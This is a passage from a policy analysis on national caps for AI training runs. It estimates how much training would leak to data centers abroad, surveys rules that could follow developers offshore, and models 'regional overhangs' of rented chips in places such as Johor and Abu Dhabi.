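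All of these figures come from models. Chen and colleagues also reviewed studies of what companies had actually done, and found that carbon prices had no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, partly because the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free. They did find a significant effect on investment, with companies under a carbon price putting more of their new projects in places without one. Studies of French and German companies found a stronger effect in industries that are less capital-intensive or otherwise easy to move.

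Under an AI cap, developers could likewise keep their existing data centers and build the next ones abroad. The shift would happen faster than in steel, because owners replace AI chips every three or four years, while a steelworks lasts for decades.

Electricity is the closest parallel to remote access. California's carbon market raises the cost of power from plants in the state, but utilities there can buy from neighbouring states over existing lines without relocating. In one model in the review, an estimated 45 percent of the cut in emissions would be offset by extra emissions in other states, an effect known as leakage. Observed data from American schemes also suggest leakage, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. A developer renting chips abroad is in much the same position as the Californian utility, so a leakage estimate in the forties is probably a better starting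 point for a cap on home data centers than the 14 percent average for whole economies.

Even that figure could be too low, for two reasons. Steel is expensive to ship and power lines have limited capacity, but a finished model can be sent overseas in half an hour. A carbon price also adds a few percent to a company's costs, while a cap forbids the largest training runs outright. However, developers would have fewer places to move to, because clusters of 100,000 chips are much less widespread than coal plants.

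### Rules that follow a developer abroad

A country that wants to reduce this leakage can regulate the model when the company sells it at home, regulate the company and its people wherever they work, or control what they take abroad.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties whether it trained the model in Paris or in Johor. For models above the Act's threshold, those duties normally include testing for serious risks, reporting incidents and securing the weights. A cap could work the same way, by barring the sale at home of any model trained above the limit, so that moving the training abroad wouldn't help a developer sell to its home customers. Such a rule would be strong if the United States or the EU adopted it, because few developers can do without those markets, but weak if a small country did.

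It also has gaps, because a developer might keep its largest model for its own research instead of selling it, or publish the weights from abroad for anyone to download. The government would also have to find out how many operations a foreign run took. Customs officials have the same trouble finding out how much carbon was emitted in making imported steel. The EU has been trying to do this since its carbon border adjustment entered into force in early 2026, according to Wilton Park (2026).

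A cap could instead apply to every company with a parent at home, including its foreign subsidiaries and any training it does on rented computers. The headquarters test in the American chip rules is a precedent. To escape such a cap, a developer would have to become a truly foreign company. Its founders could also resign and start a new company abroad, unless the law bound citizens as well as companies. Even then, many of their researchers might not be citizens and so would not be bound.

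China has proposed the third kind of rule. In October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Other items would need a licence. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that a separate duty to register some transfers in advance has applied since 16 October.

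The list is meant to keep Chinese technology in China and does not cap what a developer may train, but it would make leaving harder. Putting a restricted model on foreign servers would count as an export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so a departing developer might have to leave its best model behind. Letting foreigners use the model over a network would not count, which is almost the same distinction BIS made in 2009 between shipping a computer and renting it out.

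The draft also exempts technology that is already public, and many of the best Chinese models are free to download. It is poorly suited to offshore training too, because a model first trained in Johor was never in China to be exported, although the company's engineers may have taken restricted methods with them. The rare earth controls that China announced in October 2025 and soon suspended did cover some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, as Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains. A similar rule for AI could cover a model trained anywhere with Chinese methods, but proving which methods a developer had used would be very hard.

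The three kinds of rule would have done very different things in the two comparisons.

| Rule | Bitcoin mining | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the home market | Little effect, because miners could sell bitcoins anywhere | Cuts modelled leakage by 6 to 9 points |
| Tied to nationality or parent company | Would have covered Chinese miners abroad, but not the Americans who expanded | Would cover a company's own foreign plants, but not its foreign rivals |
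| Controls on what leaves | An export ban on mining machines would have slowed the move | Could raise leakage by keeping clean technology from other countries |

China closed its home market to bitcoin in 2021 by banning trading along with mining, but the network recovered. AI companies are more like steel companies than bitcoin miners, because they need customers in particular countries. For a large economy, a rule tied to its market is therefore probably the best single addition to a cap. A rule on parent companies would cover models a developer keeps for itself.

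Neither would stop a foreign rival that sells nothing in the capped country from buying the chips that capped developers no longer need, probably at a lower price. Carbon pricing has the same problem, because it lowers the world price of coal and oil, so other countries burn more. A country acting alone can prevent this only if it also controls who gets the chips, which the United States can do for now but Britain and France can't.

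## Whether offshore computing creates regional overhangs

If a government caps its own developers' training runs while data centers abroad keep buying chips, someone abroad may eventually be able to do a much larger run than any before, without building anything first. This capacity for a sudden jump, called a regional overhang, worries people who want AI to advance gradually. Judging by simple arithmetic, the overhang probably stays small while the capped developers rent chips abroad, but it could be large if the renting suddenly ended. Its actual size is unknown because nobody has measured how many chips in any host region could work on a single run.

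### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an overhang predates large training runs. Several AI researchers had argued that processing power beyond a human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within another two decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if the software took longer. Chips would keep getting cheaper during the wait, so when someone finally wrote the program, there would be enough hardware to run a great many copies.

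AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, uses the term in this sense in *Hardware overhang* (2018). A commenter on its *Cruxes for overhang* gave the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train and needs about eight to run. The chips that trained it could therefore run about 1,250 copies.

Later the worry shifted from running AI to training it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress that then ends completely. Chips would improve during the ban, so the first models trained after it could use far more computing power than any before them, and five years of progress might happen in a short time. The article found no similar jump in other technologies. One reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by research on the technology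 itself, while AI may be held back by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The reply seems right for a cap on training runs, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their users.

By then the term had so many meanings that Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed avoiding it. The discussion there mentions, among other uses, the possibility that small, unmonitored developers could make a lot of progress. That use is the closest to the fear about host regions.

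AI Impacts measures an overhang by how much leading developers could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and were allowed to. On this view, an overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then catch up to where they would have been without the limit.

Some people have used the idea of an overhang to argue for building AI faster, reasoning that if the smartest models always needed most of the world's chips, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of such models. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody yet knows how to make such models safe. A milder version of the argument, applied to offshore training, is that letting developers keep renting computing power abroad at least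 keeps their progress gradual.

### Chips, methods and empty data centers

A region's overhang could consist of chips already in use. Companies might be using chips in Johor or Abu Dhabi to answer users' questions or choose videos for a social network, and the chips' owners could switch them to training if they were close enough together and had fast connections.

A regional overhang could also consist of methods. Developers who can't do large runs have a reason to get more out of small ones, and they may find improvements that nobody has yet tried at scale. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term for new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster after 15 years, mostly because of better algorithms.

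Finally, companies might build data centers for tenants that a government later bars from using them. The chips would be installed and powered but have no customer, so a new tenant could rent them all at once.

A developer can take its methods anywhere, since only the chips and data centers are tied to a place. It would gain the most from those methods if a large cluster suddenly became available to rent.

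### A cap at home and growth abroad

Suppose a country's largest training run has used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as many as Grok 4's, and the government caps runs at that size. On the day of the cap, data centers abroad could do a run just as large in 90 days. Their computing power then triples every year, as the world's stock did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Without the cap, the country's own runs would have grown just as fast. Leakage, L, is the share of that lost growth that reappears abroad. After t years:

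largest run possible = 5 × 10²⁶ × 3ᵗ

largest run made = 5 × 10²⁶ × (1 + L × (3ᵗ − 1))

The number in brackets is the gap, or how many times larger the possible run is than the one made.

| Years after the cap | Largest run possible | Largest run made, leakage 0 | Largest run made, leakage one half | Largest run made, leakage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (3) | 1.0 × 10²⁷ (1.5) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ (1) |
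| 2 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (9) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ (1.8) | 4.5 × 10²⁷ (1) |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ (27) | 7.0 × 10²⁷ (1.9) | 1.35 × 10²⁸ (1) |

A cap that works well leaves a much larger overhang than one with 50 percent leakage. With no leakage, the gap grows as fast as the chips do. With any leakage, it stays below 1 divided by the leakage, however long the cap lasts. Leakage of 50 percent keeps the gap below 2, and even 10 percent keeps it below 10.

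A government could avoid most of the gap by raising its cap gradually, as AI Impacts also suggests. If the cap doubled every year while chips abroad tripled, the gap after three years would be about 3.4-fold instead of 27-fold, even with no leakage.

The figure of 27 is close to an upper limit, partly because tripling is fast. Before the remote-access rule, Everlyn and colleagues expected the electrical power that big Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts. OpenAI's recent growth suggests that chips also do about a third more computing per watt each year, since its electrical power tripled annually while its computing power quadrupled. Together, these two trends would multiply the leased computing power by 4.7 in three years. The forecast covers only Chinese leases, though, and other computing in the host countries may grow faster.

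In the model, all the chips abroad can also be combined for a single training run. Completing the starting run in 90 days would take about 71,000 B200s, and a run 27 times larger would take 1.9 million. At the 3.1 kilowatts per chip that Humain plans in Saudi Arabia, the larger run would need about 6 gigawatts, more than the whole campus planned for Abu Dhabi. Future chips would need less power for the same run, but the sites would still have to be linked. If developers could combine only a tenth of the chips added after the cap, the gap after three years with no leakage would be a factor of 3.6.

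The model also assumes that nobody abroad does large runs independently. AI Impacts points out that a limit in one country helps developers outside it, and a foreign rival that was already growing would use some of the chips whether or not anything leaked. The model therefore fits a region with plenty of chips and no frontier developer better than it fits China or the United States.

The gap is also measured in operations, and a run with 27 times as many won't necessarily produce the model that three years of steady progress would have. AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better for a developer that did a 10²⁷ run a year earlier. Developers would also have missed the revenue, staff and research help that better models would have brought them. How much they would lose is a guess, because no developer has yet stopped increasing the size of its runs for three years and then tried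 to catch up.

### Whether renting drains an overhang or builds one

The last column of the table shows how renting could reduce an overhang. If developers use every new chip abroad for larger and larger training runs, the world sees a bigger model each year and no hidden capacity builds up. Chinese companies have behaved somewhat like this. According to Tom's Hardware, overseas leases let ByteDance and Alibaba train models meant to perform as well as those of Western labs. Anyone who tries those models learns something about what the rented chips can do.

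But the table assumes that the number of chips abroad doesn't depend on the renters, which is probably wrong for Johor. Data centers there bought chips because Chinese companies had promised to rent them. Suppose that all the leaked computing power runs on chips that wouldn't otherwise have been added. After three years at a leakage of one half, the chips abroad could do a run 40 times the size of the cap, while developers would be doing runs 14 times its size. The gap would be a factor of 2.9, which is still fairly small.

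If the host country or the chip supplier then shut these developers out, they could again do only capped runs at home, while the chips abroad could do a run 40 times larger, or 53 times larger at a leakage of 1. If nobody had ever rented, the figure would have been 27. Renting therefore keeps the gap small while it continues, but leaves more chips abroad, and so a larger gap, if it ends.

The former tenants would also be best able to use those chips, since they would have been doing runs 14 times the size of the cap until they lost access. If they regained access a year later through a new provider or a diplomatic deal, they could scale up much more easily than a developer who had trained only at home.

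Sudden changes of this kind are quite possible. The US–China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, as Garcia Herrero notes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews leases case by case, so it could approve or refuse many at once after a summit. A cap could also end abruptly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a foreign model alarmed the government.

### How much computing power could switch to training

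Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, other users would have had more than 8 million of them. Eight million H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation could do about 50 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

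This is the best evidence that a large reserve of convertible chips exists, but it covers the whole world and doesn't show that the chips are idle. Epoch AI thinks the other chips mostly run smaller developers' models, open models, recommender systems, and AI for video, biology and robotics. Their owners would lose paying customers by switching the chips to training, so anyone who wanted to train on them would have to outbid those customers.

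A company can quickly gain access to a large amount of computing power by renting it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could complete a training run almost twice the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. Both companies are American, and the chips stayed in Tennessee. A similar deal for a data center in Johor, Malaysia, would have been no harder technically, although few companies can pay that much.

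The overhang may not last. OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power every year while the world's was tripling. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's computing power and kept up that pace, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Customers' demand for frontier models would then have used up the overhang without any government action.

It's much less clear how many of the convertible chips are in host regions. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, but some of that is outside the United States. Everlyn and colleagues count by location and expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2026. Asia outside China would have about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2.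 Those figures include data centers that run email and banking software, so they can't be used to work out the number of AI chips.

### What happened to capacity meant for Chinese tenants

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the first real test of whether shutting tenants out leaves the chips they rented idle. Garcia Herrero cites figures that put about two-thirds of the computing power China rents abroad in Southeast Asia. Estimates of China's total rentals abroad range from 670,000 to about a million H100-equivalents, so Southeast Asia's share would be roughly 450,000 to 680,000. If all of that capacity lost its tenants and could be used together, it could complete in 90 days a training run three or four times the size of Grok 4's.

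No event has yet left hundreds of thousands of chips without users. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning that sellers had more servers than buyers wanted, but rents did not fall for every chip. In the week to 28 November, the rent of a B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85 an hour, while the rent of a B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 and rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If hundreds of thousands of chips had lost their users, rents for the other models should have fallen too.

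The American rule may explain some of the difference. A Chinese tenant can use up to 333 B200s without a licence but only 222 B300s, and the two chips are equally fast at 16 and 8 bits, so small tenants have a reason to prefer B200s. This is a guess. The price data are also poor. The index from the start-up Liquid Compute, which Stan reported a few days earlier, put a B300 at $7.19 an hour, a third less than the EconoTimes figure. Both sources show that B300 rents fell, but neither gives the number of unrented machines.

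Long waits for new chips should help the owners find other tenants. Stan reports that new GB300 orders take 14 to 26 weeks to arrive and that B300 orders take longer. A company that needs chips this winter may therefore have to rent someone else's. Lee (2026) reports in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google were already driving the next expansion of AI capacity in Malaysia. These two companies may want the buildings and grid connections that Chinese tenants leave, even if they bring their own chips.

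A data center can have empty space without having idle chips. Garcia Herrero finds that landlords own 84 percent of data centers in the region. In many of these buildings, the tenant or a cloud company owns the servers, so a landlord who loses a customer may be left with an empty hall and no servers for training a model. Everlyn and colleagues found that China had high vacancy rates and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time, because the industry had built much of its space for ordinary customers.

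Some of the planned capacity may also never be built, in which case it would not add to an overhang. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that projects could have trouble getting funding if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with the American rule.

Growth in the host region has nominally stopped for now. Nvidia has halted shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it works out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report described in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). In the model, a stock of chips that triples every year produces a 27-fold gap in three years, while a fixed stock produces no gap. A halt of a few weeks changes little, but a year-long halt would matter more for a future overhang than whether new customers rent the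 chips already there.

### Methods that nobody has tried at scale

Chinese developers have had the strongest reason to look for efficient methods. Hugging Face hosts most open models, and its *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes developers adapting more models to Chinese chips, and efficient open models gaining users, as American controls tightened. Efficiency also helps developers who face no controls, so the controls did not cause all of this change.

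Epoch AI found that from late 2021 to January 2025, the largest Chinese training runs grew by a factor of 2.9 a year and the largest elsewhere by 4.8. At their growth rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the size of the largest runs elsewhere, which means those runs were about eight times as large. If Chinese developers had suddenly gained enough chips to match them, they could have tried their methods at that scale.

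That gap wasn't an overhang in January 2025, because the chips weren't available to them. But it suggests how quickly things could change if a developer with good methods gained access to a large cluster. A method that doubled what a model learned from each operation would make an eight-fold increase in computing power equivalent to a sixteen-fold one, if the method still worked as well on the larger run.

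The overhang argument is weakest where it assumes that developers with limited computing will find methods that also work at larger scale. Some improvements only become worthwhile in large models, so a developer confined to small runs may never find them, and others may fade as models grow. AI Impacts doubts that a cap would even lead developers to find more efficient methods, because they already have every reason to look for them and can't easily move engineers from building large clusters to inventing algorithms. China's experience suggests that limits do lead to more efficient methods, but Chinese developers also used distillation from American models, and nobody has separated the two effects.

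Methods are also the least regional of the three. Developers publish many of their best ones, and engineers who change jobs take the rest to their new employers. If a Chinese company found a way to train twice as efficiently and described it in a paper, an American company with more chips would gain more from it.

### Whether host regions could do a frontier run themselves

A region can have all the chips it needs and still lack a company able to train a frontier model. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that Malaysia's data centers come mainly from American and Chinese technology giants, which are spending billions of dollars there. Nobody seems to have counted how many people in Malaysia, Norway or any other host country have worked on a large training run.

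The United Arab Emirates has the best claim to having developers of its own. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The 64,000 chips that Abu Dhabi's two finished buildings might hold could do a run about 120 times larger in 90 days. If nobody in the country has done a much bigger run since Falcon, it will have the clearest regional overhang anywhere once the buildings are running. But OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the site, so Emirati developers may never have access to most of the chips.

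Falcon also suggests that the location of the chips matters little, since the institute trained it on chips rented from Amazon. Developers in a host country can likewise rent chips abroad, and foreign developers can rent chips in the host country. The number of engineers in Johor therefore limits what Malaysian companies can train there, but it doesn't limit what foreign developers can train there.

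A shortage of local experts also needn't last. xAI was founded in 2023 and had trained Grok 4 by 2025. It had plenty of money and could hire in California, which has the world's largest pool of AI researchers, so a company in Johor or Abu Dhabi would probably take longer. But if a host government started a developer on the day a cap took effect, it might be ready in three or four years, when the model's gap would be at its widest.

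If capability jumps in a host region in the next year or two, the most plausible cause is an experienced foreign developer renting a large share of the region's chips. The US government can at least give orders to an American developer, but it has much less power over one that has left the United States to escape a cap, or over a Chinese developer renting through a company nobody has linked to it.

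### The missing measurements

Nobody publishes the number of AI chips in each connected cluster in a host country, so nobody can calculate the largest training run possible there. The disclosure law Malaysia is considering would require disclosure of the number of GPUs in each data center, according to AsiaOne, but it would be far more useful if it also covered which buildings have fast links between them.

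Garcia Herrero suggests watching rents, Malaysia's server imports, American licence decisions, cancelled leases, new project approvals and whether American cloud companies take the space that Chinese tenants leave. These would show whether chips are idle, but not whether those in use are training models or serving users. Cloud companies could report monthly totals for each use in each country without naming any customer.

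The size of the largest run actually made is just as hard to find out, because developers rarely publish how many operations they used. A host government could ask every developer that rents more than, say, 5,000 chips for the size of its largest run. It could also ask local companies how many of their staff had worked on a run above 10²⁵ operations. The best test of an untried method would be to train models with and without it at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and see whether its advantage holds, shrinks or grows.

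The American licensing deadline of 17 February 2027 would be a good time to start, because many Chinese companies' leases may end within the same few weeks. While chips are scarce, shutting tenants out does little to create an overhang if the chips go to hundreds of ordinary customers. The worrying result would be one new tenant leasing several neighboring clusters at once and having them connected.
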